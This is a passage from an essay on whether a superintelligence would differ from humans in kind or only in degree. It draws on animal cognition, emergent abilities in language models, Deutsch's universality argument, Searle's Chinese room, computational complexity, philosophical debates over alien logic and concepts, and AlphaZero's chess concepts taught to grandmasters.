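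In 2008 the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued for a discontinuity between human and animal minds without relying on anything immaterial. They said that many animals can perceive relations between things, but only humans can think about relations between relations. In one test of this, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose between another identical pair and a mismatched pair. The correct pair shares no shape with the original, so the animal has to notice that the shapes in each pair are related in the same way. Pigeons and baboons have succeeded with large arrays of pictures, but they did worse as the number of pictures fell. Penn's group inferred that the animals were responding to how varied the array looked rather than to the relation of sameness.

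Other researchers think humans just have more capacity. The anthropologist Dwight Read, also in 2008, argued that chimpanzees can deal with only two, or at most three, concepts at a time. Part of his evidence was nut-cracking, in which a chimpanzee has to coordinate a nut, a stone to hit it with and another to rest it on. He thought that such a small working memory rules out recursive thinking, in which a person applies a step to its own result. In 2024, Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued more broadly that the general capacity to process information increased in the human line, and that this difference of degree produced what look like separate human abilities in language, mathematics and elsewhere. On Adler's scheme, that would make the difference between humans and apes superficial.

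Logic offers a precedent for a difference of degree becoming a difference of kind. With three variables, we can write a sentence saying that there are three unordered things, which is impossible with two variables, however long the sentence. Recursion is a less convincing example, because a slightly larger memory allows only slightly deeper nesting. People lose track of sentences like "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" after two levels, but they can go on indefinitely by writing things down.

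If the difference is one of capacity, apes should succeed at relating relations when the task is made less demanding, and people should fail when their memories are overloaded. If Penn's group is right, making the task easier shouldn't help apes. Some chimpanzees have passed the matching test after learning plastic tokens for "same" and "different". This fits the capacity theory, because a token turns a relation into a single thing, much as speed combines distance and time into one number. A sceptic can reply that the chimpanzee is matching tokens rather than comparing the relations themselves.

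Experiments on chimpanzees' memory give little support to the common claim that chimpanzees have better working memories than we do, and they are less of a problem for the capacity theory than they first seemed. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, could see five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second and then touch their positions in order after squares had covered them. He did better than university students, but he had practised a great deal, and later experiments found that people who practised could match or beat him. The task also measures how many positions someone can take in at a glance, which isn't the same as how many things they can relate in one step.

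### Whether the same step could happen again

The writer Magnus Vinding repeats that claim about working memory in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks individual brainpower explains much less of the gap between humans and chimpanzees than people assume. Humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate closely within their groups. These traits let people accumulate knowledge and technology over generations, while each generation of chimpanzees starts nearly from nothing. Most of the resulting gap lies between early and modern humans, who Vinding supposes had roughly the same potential to learn.

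Vinding calls symbolic language and cumulative technology "zero-to-one" differences. A species can go from no science to some science only once. After that it can improve its theories, but these improvements are smaller than the original step. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect AI to differ from us as we differ from chimpanzees.

Vinding is persuasive about the importance of culture. According to a commenter on a related forum post, Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* gives examples of European explorers who couldn't survive where local people lived comfortably, and of small, isolated groups that lost the ability to make boats. Those groups' brains hadn't changed, but a child raised among people learns their language and a chimpanzee raised the same way doesn't, so some difference between individual brains must matter too. Vinding's argument also shows only that nobody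 can take the step from no science to science twice. We could entirely lack some other capacity and find it hard to name, as a chimpanzee would have found it hard to name mathematics.

Vinding also disputes the view that all humans fall within a narrow band on a scale of intelligence, with plenty of room above, and uses chess as evidence. Beginners have ratings of around 300, the highest human rating is 2,882, and he cites estimates that perfect play would be rated about 3,600. The range among humans would then be more than three times as wide as the gap between the best human and perfect play. However, chess is a poor guide to other subjects because it has a highest possible standard. Once both players make almost no mistakes, most games are drawn, so neither can gain a large rating lead over the other.

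The similarity of human brains is also poor evidence that a small change in design is enough to get from a dunce to a genius. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares brains to rocket cars. A car that barely moves because its fuel tank is broken looks almost the same as one that does hundreds of miles an hour, and an afternoon's work may fix it. Somebody building a first car from scratch has much further to go, even if it already moves at the same crawl. Less intelligent people may likewise have the same design as geniuses, with more faults in it. If so, we can learn very little from the range of human intelligence about what a better design would do.

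The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is also only one case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, notes that chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards but don't dominate them, and that leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. So greater intelligence doesn't generally bring control over other species. The post suggests that humans have crossed some divide that other animals haven't, and says it is an open question whether there is another above us. Leaving that question open is reasonable, because even if a threshold explained the human case, we couldn't infer from that one case whether there is another or where it would be.

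### Sudden abilities in language models

With language models, researchers don't have to rely on one case with its intermediates missing. They can train a series of models that differ mainly in size and look for jumps. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent examples. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and they defined emergence in general as quantitative changes that result in "qualitative changes in behavior". That is close to Adler's superficial difference in kind. (Other researchers, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), use the word for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have.)

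GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at that size. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its makers suggested that the design might be at fault, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design. Writing out intermediate steps helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. As Wei and colleagues had warned, that threshold wasn't fixed, and much smaller models have since learned to benefit from doing so.

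A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If each digit of an answer is right with probability *p*, the chance of getting all *L* digits right is *p*^*L*, as with a chain of steps, and the average number of wrong digits is *L*(1 − *p*). The table shows what happens to ten-digit answers as *p* increases.

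| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

As models get larger, the number of mistakes falls steadily, but an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The jumps disappeared when the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. They also disappeared under the all-or-nothing score when the researchers used many more questions, because the smaller models got a few right. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities, though this figure would mean less if most of the tests used those scores anyway. The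 group also made abilities seem to emerge in networks that process images by choosing a suitable score.

The argument explains only some of the jumps. Wei's group had already acknowledged that exact scoring could hide gradual gains, but added that jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined two such tests using the probability that a model gave to the right option, which can change by any amount. Performance still rose sharply once the model's error at predicting ordinary text fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several tasks, including arithmetic with remainders, on which it argues that performance jumps whatever the score. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer's group used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench, because four models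 of increasing size with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below the cut-off.

A difference in kind can arise from a quantity that changes smoothly, as when water warms steadily until it boils. It matters whether the threshold is in the thing itself or only in how we score it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a threshold that is only in the scoring. If a hidden score *z* grows steadily with a model's size and the test records only whether *z* exceeds some value τ, the result jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing in the model changed abruptly. Such a threshold may still matter to people who use the model, since a bank can't use a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit, but it doesn't show whether the model has begun to reason differently.

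Two recent sets of experiments looked for jumps inside the models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Training starts from random values, so the researchers repeated it hundreds of times with different ones. At many model sizes, some models succeeded and others failed, with few in between. This was still true when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could easily see a sudden jump.

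But they also found a threshold in depth. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide the researchers made them, and successful models appeared abruptly once there were enough layers.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked individual models through training. In one task, a model had to continue a string of digits that had already appeared once in the text. The probability it gave the right digit stayed tiny for most of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. This jump came at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. At the same moment, several of the model's *attention heads*, which select the earlier words that the model draws on, switched from weighting all earlier words about equally to focusing on the right ones.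 When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it immediately gained most of the ability.

They also trained models on a version of the odd-or-even lamp problem, in which each lamp had three switches hidden among sixteen. The models learned to predict the lamps one at a time, each quite suddenly, as we might expect, because finding only two of a lamp's three switches doesn't help to predict it. When the researchers steered the models' attention towards the right switches, the models learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately, so the hard part had been finding which factors to relate.

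These results fit Adler's definition of a superficial difference in kind. The version of a model that can continue the digits has the same parts as the one that can't, with different values in them. But the experiments tested simple skills in small models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The largest models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so we can't yet say whether a new ability in one of them reflects a threshold or a lucky run.

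## The argument that human minds are already universal

Even if a threshold separates humans from other apes, there may not be another one above us. Some people think there can't be, because they believe human minds are *universal*, meaning that with enough time and memory they can work out or understand anything that any mind can. If so, a superintelligence could reach answers much sooner than we do, but we could eventually reach them too.

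The best-known defender of this view is David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing. He argued for it in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and again in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*.

1. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
2. Brains are physical, and a computer could in principle reproduce whatever they do, so understanding is a kind of computation.
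3. A person could therefore carry out whatever computation another mind uses to understand something, so minds differ only in speed and memory.
4. People can add to their own speed and memory, with paper, with computers and perhaps one day with implants.
5. People can therefore come to understand anything that any mind can.

In the book, Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that our brains might be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee's can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch argued that if we only lack speed or memory, computers can supply them. If we lack something that no computer could supply, he argued, Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considered no better than believing in the supernatural.

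That second answer is weak, because something that another mind can explain and we can't is still explainable. Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that every interesting problem is soluble. He defends it by saying that anyone who claims a limit should explain why it exists, and that nobody has done this well. That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who claims to have found a particular limit, but it doesn't show that no limits exist. The case for universality therefore depends mostly on the numbered argument.

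### Enough paper

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. He modelled it on a clerk doing calculations, so a clerk can do whatever the machine does. He also showed that one such machine can imitate any other whose description is written on its tape. A person who can follow that machine's rules can therefore run any program, given enough tape.

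No real computer, and no person with a notebook, has unlimited tape, so some programs are too long to fit. Deutsch accepts this. He told Patel that many cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. When he says that we can run any program, he means that speed and memory are the only limits.

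Every physical mind is finite, so the concession doesn't show that some other mind has an ability we lack. But it makes universality less informative, because two minds may both be universal in Deutsch's sense even though only one has enough memory for a certain program. They become equal only when we imagine giving both unlimited memory, which removes the difference we wanted to know about.

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly over a similar point in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that brains are extremely general, in the sense that a Turing machine is general, but accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. So a mind that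 is general in theory may still be badly suited to some subjects.

A system is universal only for some purpose. Decimal notation can represent any whole number, but not the square root of two exactly. A person with enough paper is universal for computation, but that doesn't establish that she is universal for understanding.

### The man in the room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the ones the rules specify. His answers are so good that the people outside think he is fluent. He has carried out every step of the program in the rulebook, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation.

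Searle concluded that no computer understands anything just by running a program. Many critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a brain can understand Chinese although none of its neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic can reply that his head would then contain two minds, only one of which understood Chinese.

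Either answer is a problem for the universality argument. If Searle is right, carrying out a computation isn't enough for understanding, and if his critics are right, it produces understanding, but not in the man. If the rulebook contained a superintelligence's program for physics instead of one for Chinese, the room might understand physics that no human does, while the man inside would still only be matching shapes.

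People can also understand things that they can't compute. Deutsch himself gave Patel an example. If the laws of physics included a function that nobody could calculate, we could still write it as *f*(*x*), study its properties and understand its role in the world. He is probably right, but his example, like that of the man in the room who computes without understanding, makes it harder to infer what we can understand from what we can compute.

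Deutsch could reply that he doesn't expect anyone to gain understanding by following rules on paper. When a child learns Chinese, her neurons follow rules she knows nothing about, and she understands the language because the program runs in her own brain and connects with everything else she knows. A human brain might run a superintelligence's program in the same way. But Turing's result doesn't show that a human brain could learn that program or would have room for it.

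### Thirty-two million years

The man in the room would also be extremely slow. Nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but 10¹⁵ operations a second is a fairly low estimate. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) cites Bostrom's estimate of at most 10¹⁷. At the lower figure, a person doing one operation a second without sleeping would take about 32 million years to reproduce one second of brain activity.

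| Brain activity to reproduce | One person, at 10¹⁵ operations a second | One person, at 10¹⁷ | Eight billion people, at 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 32 million years | 3.2 billion years | 35 hours |
| Ten minutes | 19 billion years | 1.9 trillion years | 2.4 years |
| One year | 10¹⁵ years | 10¹⁷ years | 125,000 years |

Working through ten minutes of conversation would take one person longer than the universe has existed. The whole human race could do it in a few years, but only if the work divided perfectly and nobody spent any time passing on results.

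By these figures, a person with only paper could never match a faster mind in practice. But a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would close the gap completely, because the ratio between the clerk's speed and the brain's is fixed. Other gaps, like the one between the two ways of sorting a list, grow with the size of the problem, so no fixed increase in speed can close them.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that philosophers have paid too little attention to such gaps. As Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains, the main distinction is between *polynomial* work, which grows as a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, and *exponential* work, which grows like 2^*n*. When *n* is 1,000, *n*² is a million and 2^*n* is a number with 302 digits. Aaronson compares this to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading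 every possible 400-page book, and says that gaps this large are in effect qualitative. (The boundary isn't perfect. A method that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps is exponential, but in practice it would be much faster than one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.)

The universality argument's only requirement is that a task take a finite number of steps, and by that standard almost anyone can do almost anything. Aaronson describes a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956 about how long it takes to find a mathematical proof. If a proof has at most a thousand symbols, each a 0 or a 1, a clerk who knows no mathematics can find it by writing out every possible string and checking whether each one is a valid proof. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before even a computer had checked them. If this clerk counts as able to find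 the proof, then we learn very little about people from the claim that they can understand anything.

Computing resources also matter in the dispute over Searle's room. The rulebook could be just a table that gives a suitable reply to every possible conversation history. Aaronson assumes that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them decides that the other is conscious. On that assumption the table is finite, so a computer could in principle use it to pass for a person, though the table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe.

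Many of Searle's critics agreed that such a table would understand nothing, but argued that a compact, efficient program could converse as well as a person only if it contained concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but is reluctant to accept that efficiency could determine whether something is conscious. If the critics are right, though, using time and memory efficiently is part of what makes something a mind, and systems that differ in speed and memory could also differ in whether they understand anything at all.

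### Twenty-one pigeons

A person who can count sees at once that 21 pigeons can't fit into 20 holes unless at least two share. A program that tries every arrangement has about 2 × 10²⁷ to check, which would take about 66 billion years at a billion a second. Aaronson reports that large classes of cleverer search methods also need exponentially many steps on puzzles like this one.

Even if the program is running on a universal computer, it still lacks the idea it needs. We may be in the same position with some of our hardest problems, searching through cases when a mind with the right idea would see the answer immediately. A defender of universality can reply that we could use the idea too once somebody told us, just as a programmer can teach the program to count. This reply works for ideas as simple as counting, but it doesn't show that every useful idea is simple enough for us to learn.

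The amount of computation that problems require would limit a superintelligence too. Aaronson stresses that when computer scientists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that it seems at least as hard for people as for computers. For example, nobody can factor enormous numbers by insight. If the work doubles with every item added to a problem, a mind a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items. Some people who think human minds are universal expect much useful reasoning to become harder in this way, because it involves searching possibilities that multiply at every step. They therefore expect superintelligence to be less powerful than people might assume from its hardware.

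Whether they are right depends on how many important problems have shortcuts that we haven't found. The P versus NP problem is the question of whether a solution that is easy to check is always easy to find. Nearly all experts assume that it isn't, but, as with P and NC, nobody has proved this, and there could still be shortcuts for the problems that matter to us.

### Adding speed and memory

Since paper is too slow, the universality argument depends on improving people themselves. Deutsch told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to think just as fast. He also doesn't think it would matter if another mind had special hardware for concepts that we lack. Such hardware could only be a computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could send the same signals. For example, if someone was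 born without the part of the brain that produces love, an implant that did the same job would let them feel it.

Patel doubted that people could expand their brains so easily. Even if they could, it isn't clear that the enlarged mind would be the same mind. Deutsch himself guesses that someone could give an ape a fully human intellect by changing its brain, neuron by neuron, until it held the program of a human mind. If that shows what apes can understand, then apes can understand quantum theory, and human minds are nothing special. But if the procedure replaces the ape's mind with a human one, it doesn't show what apes can understand, and rebuilding a human brain to match a superintelligence's wouldn't show what humans can understand either.

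A defender can answer that people, unlike apes, could design their own improvements. This is a good answer, because learning changes the brain too. A physicist thinks very differently from the five-year-old she once was, and we still say that she came to understand physics. She changed gradually and kept most of her memories and concerns. Perhaps a person could become a superintelligence through a long series of similar changes, each of which she understood and chose. But nobody has shown that such a path leads to every possible mind. The person at the end of it might also be unable to explain what she knew to those who hadn't taken it, as a physicist can't explain semiconductors to a five-year-old.

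The argument also uses "memory" in two senses. It can mean a store of notes, which paper extends easily, or the number of factors that a mind can relate in one step, which paper can't always extend without an unreasonable amount of time or effort. Someone with an implant that let her relate thirty factors at once would probably start to reason by methods that nobody else could use. She would have gained only "memory", but others might reasonably say that she had a new kind of mind.

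### Where universality begins

Some people learn quantum theory as teenagers and others never master algebra, which raises the question of which humans are supposed to be universal. If universality is all or nothing, it must begin at some level of ability. Two people just above and just below that level would be almost equally able, yet only one of them could understand everything.

Patel raised a similar objection. He said between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, and people at this level can't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain damage. He thought a difficulty shared by 24 per cent of the population had to come from software, meaning things like what people have learned and what they want.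 An acquaintance of his, for example, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. When Deutsch's own relatives were forced to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unknown trait that affects how adults treat them in early childhood. Patel replied that parents would have to respond reliably to a trait that researchers had missed. Patel's explanation, that genes affect intelligence directly, is more plausible. But it doesn't show that anyone has a fixed limit on what they can understand, since genes might only affect how quickly people learn.

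The best reply to the objection relies on that possibility. Imagine a woman of average ability who spends her life trying to understand one theorem by the mathematician Terence Tao, with no job to do and experts to answer all her questions. It might take her twenty years, but it is hard to point to a step in the proof that she could never follow. It also makes sense that the threshold for universality is so close to the human range, because if it were much lower, an earlier species would probably have crossed it and built a civilisation before us. People with severe brain damage may fall below the threshold, but that doesn't show that healthy people do.

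This reply assumes that the woman remembers what she learns. Suppose she learns ten new ideas a week and forgets 2 per cent of what she knows each week. She will level off at 500 ideas, where she forgets ten a week, as many as she learns. Someone who learns twenty a week and forgets 1 per cent will level off at 2,000. If understanding a theory requires knowing a thousand ideas at once, the woman will never understand it, however long she studies. She could do better by keeping notes or by grouping several ideas into one, but the example shows how a difference in the rate of learning can become a difference in what someone can ever know.

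The reply also covers only learning, and following a proof is usually easier than finding it. If a superintelligence made a discovery and didn't explain it, people would have to make the discovery themselves.

### People with their tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that individual brains may be the wrong thing to compare. Like Vinding, they credit humanity's progress to knowledge and technology rather than to better brains, and they say modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which people gain by using tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people aided by AI.

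They accept that speed is a real human limitation. In chess, a human paired with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few real-world tasks are like this. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they think people can automate the fast parts and keep control of the whole. In many other areas, they think people are already close to the best possible performance and most of the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

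*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, objects that people with AI can't lose this comparison, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

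The reply also offers protein structure prediction as an example where speed wasn't the problem. Human efforts had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. But scientists were already using computers when they got stuck, and people designed AlphaFold, so Narayanan and Kapoor could count this as people doing better with a better tool. It is hard to think of a result they couldn't count this way, which illustrates the reply's complaint.

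Their two predictions are easier to test. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says that both are already failing, but its evidence is too weak to show this. Language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting, but they were still about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters and were projected to draw level by mid-2027. The prediction was about trained humans, so this result doesn't yet refute it. The evidence on persuasion is an experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which the experiment didn't test.

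AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and will eventually become so capable that today's claims about what it can't do are irrelevant. This forecast is about future systems, so it can't show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about present ones.

Counting people and their tools together makes more sense for judging what people can achieve, provided they stay in control of the tools, than for judging what they understand. Someone who copies a chess program's moves onto a board can beat the world champion without knowing why any of the moves are good, much like the man in Searle's room.

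A fairer comparison would let people use books, universities and ordinary computers, but not AI as capable as the AI they are competing with. Some defenders of universality use this comparison and claim that human civilisation would eventually solve any real-world problem that a superintelligence could. This is much more plausible than the same claim about one person with a notebook, because thousands of specialists can each understand part of the solution, although there might be nobody who understands all of it.

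### Large gaps between universal minds

Even if the universality argument is right, a large enough difference in speed or memory can still determine what happens. Encryption, for example, protects a message by making the key take too long to find. Anyone could in principle find a 128-bit key by trying every possibility, but at a trillion keys a second this would take about 10¹⁹ years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

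The same is true of contests between people. Soldiers with bows had the same kind of brains as soldiers with machine guns, and could have learned to make guns with enough time. They still lost because they couldn't learn before the battle ended.

Many people who believe that human minds are universal agree that a superintelligence could have great advantages. It might have a much larger working memory and follow many lines of thought at once, and so solve problems in a reasonable time where human scientists would need centuries. Some accept that it might use concepts too large for any human brain to hold, and that this could count as a qualitative difference. They still expect the gap between it and us to be smaller than the gap between us and chimpanzees, because they think human civilisation could eventually solve the same problems.

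## Whether the reasoning would be alien to us

Even if people could eventually solve every problem that a superintelligence can, they might still find its reasoning alien in one of several ways. The machine might follow different laws of logic, or use concepts that no human can form. It might use methods that people could learn but nobody has thought of. It might be very good at some tasks and very bad at others, in a combination not found in any person. Or it might reason much as we do, but at such length or speed that nobody could follow.

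Large gains in speed, depth, breadth or variable count could produce most of these, though not all.

| What would be alien | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| The laws of logic | None of the four, since a mind can take more steps, or larger ones, without changing what makes a step valid |
| Concepts | Variable count, if a concept has too many interdependent parts for a human to relate |
| Methods | Breadth, which turns up rare ideas, and depth, which finds plans that pay off only after many steps |
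| The mix of strengths and weaknesses | Any of the four, if a mind has far more of one than of the others |
| Length or pace | Depth and speed |

### Beings with a different logic

In the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined meeting beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. He was arguing against philosophers who took logic to describe how human minds work. These philosophers could only say that one set of laws holds for those beings and another for us. Frege said we would have found "a hitherto unknown type of madness". He thought the laws of logic are about what is true, so they apply to anyone who makes a claim. If the beings conclude that a number is both even and not even, they are mistaken, just as we would be.

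In *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991), the philosopher James Conant found a difficulty in this reply. The beings can be mistaken only if they make claims that contradict ours. But two claims contradict each other only if accepting one rules out the other, which is a logical relation. Beings who didn't recognise that relation wouldn't be disagreeing with us, and it is hard to see how they could be claiming anything. Conant thought that Frege's own view of logic pointed towards a conclusion Wittgenstein later drew, that the phrase "thought that breaks the laws of logic" doesn't describe anything, not even something impossible, and that we only imagine we have understood it.

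Wittgenstein gave the example of people who price firewood by the area of ground a pile covers, whatever its height, so they charge you more if you spread your pile out. The more we find out about them, the less they seem to use a different logic from ours. Perhaps by "more wood" they mean a larger area, in which case their logic is normal but they price wood oddly. Or perhaps they mean what we mean, and are making a silly mistake.

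Less extreme disagreements about logic do exist. For example, most mathematicians accept a short proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, that is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. Mathematicians called intuitionists reject this proof because it relies on the law that every statement is either true or false, and doesn't establish which of the two cases holds. Each side can still follow the other's reasoning, so a machine that departed from ordinary logic in this way would be no more alien to us than an intuitionist is to other mathematicians.

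### Languages that nobody could translate

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar argument about concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he assumed that a being with a different set of concepts would have a language we couldn't translate. He then asked whether it makes sense to suppose we could translate none of it.

To express a rival view of the world, the alien language would need to have many true sentences. Davidson thought we understand truth through examples such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the quoted sentence. If we can't translate a sentence, we can't say what it would mean for it to be true. So he concluded that the idea of a largely true but wholly untranslatable language makes no sense.

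Perhaps we could translate most of the language but not all of it. Davidson replied that nobody can begin to translate a language without assuming that its speakers are right about most things. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If you assume that his eyesight and his other beliefs are normal, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. But you can always explain such a disagreement by a difference in beliefs instead of concepts, so Davidson thought that nothing could clearly establish that someone's concepts differ from ours.

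Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can talk to each other, but they will never understand general relativity. If one of them became a philosopher and adopted Davidson's argument, he would wrongly conclude that there can't be true theories that he and his friends could never understand. We have no obvious reason to think we are in a better position to draw that conclusion.

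We can also have evidence that something thinks without being able to translate it. If a machine printed pages of symbols that nobody could read, and each page led it to a drug that worked, we would have good reason to believe that the symbols meant something. Davidson could answer that the drugs would help us interpret some of the symbols, and he would probably be right, but there could still be others that we never manage to interpret. His argument is strong against the possibility of a mind that is alien in every respect, but much weaker against the possibility of one that shares most of our concepts and has some that we lack.

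### Ideas that a mind cannot form

Colin McGinn, a British philosopher, thinks that there are some concepts humans can't form. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A mind that could only form ideas by copying what it perceived would be closed to atoms, even though atoms would still exist. McGinn pointed out that monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and that humans can grasp things that monkeys can't. He saw no reason why other minds couldn't grasp things that humans can't.

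McGinn argued that we cannot grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection, but it doesn't show us how the brain produces them. We can study the brain through perception, but we perceive only things in space, and nothing of that sort seems to account for experience. Scientists also infer things that nobody can perceive, such as electrons. McGinn replied that they do so to explain what we do perceive, so those inferences only lead to more physical concepts.

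If he is right, we lack a faculty that more speed, depth or breadth wouldn't supply, because an enlarged human mind would still get its concepts from the same two sources. A limit on how many variables we can hold in mind could produce a different sort of closure. If people can invent a concept only when they can hold all of its parts in mind at once, a concept with too many inseparable parts would be closed to us, but not to a mind like ours that could hold more.

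In *The End of Science?* (2020), Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis replied to McGinn and others by distinguishing the ability to represent something accurately from the ability to imagine it. Physicists have represented the quantum world accurately for a century, and their predictions are superb, but nobody finds quantum mechanics intuitive. Boudry's group thought that people who predict permanent mysteries often confuse the two abilities. They also pointed out that scientists supplement their brains with instruments, diagrams, mathematics, metaphors and each other, which they can combine in endless ways. So someone who claims that we will never understand something ought to show that no possible combination would get us any closer.

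The distinction is useful because McGinn's conclusion would be much less interesting if it meant only that a correct theory of consciousness would feel unsatisfying. But nobody could check every possible combination of aids, so the demand for proof could not be met even if the limit were real. Chimpanzees working together with good tools presumably still could not represent the theory of relativity. The reply shows that nobody has established a limit on what humans can represent, and that the history of science gives some reason for optimism.

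### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also test whether they can learn a machine's ideas. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network contains many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

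The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations, so they took the continuation it preferred and some it rejected, and searched for a direction in which the activity was consistently higher along the preferred one. They then discarded any concept that did not help another AI system learn to play the relevant positions, and any that they could reconstruct as well from the network's activity on human games as from its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

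Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. The player who improved most went from none out of 12 to five, and the one who improved least went from six out of 16 to seven out of 15.

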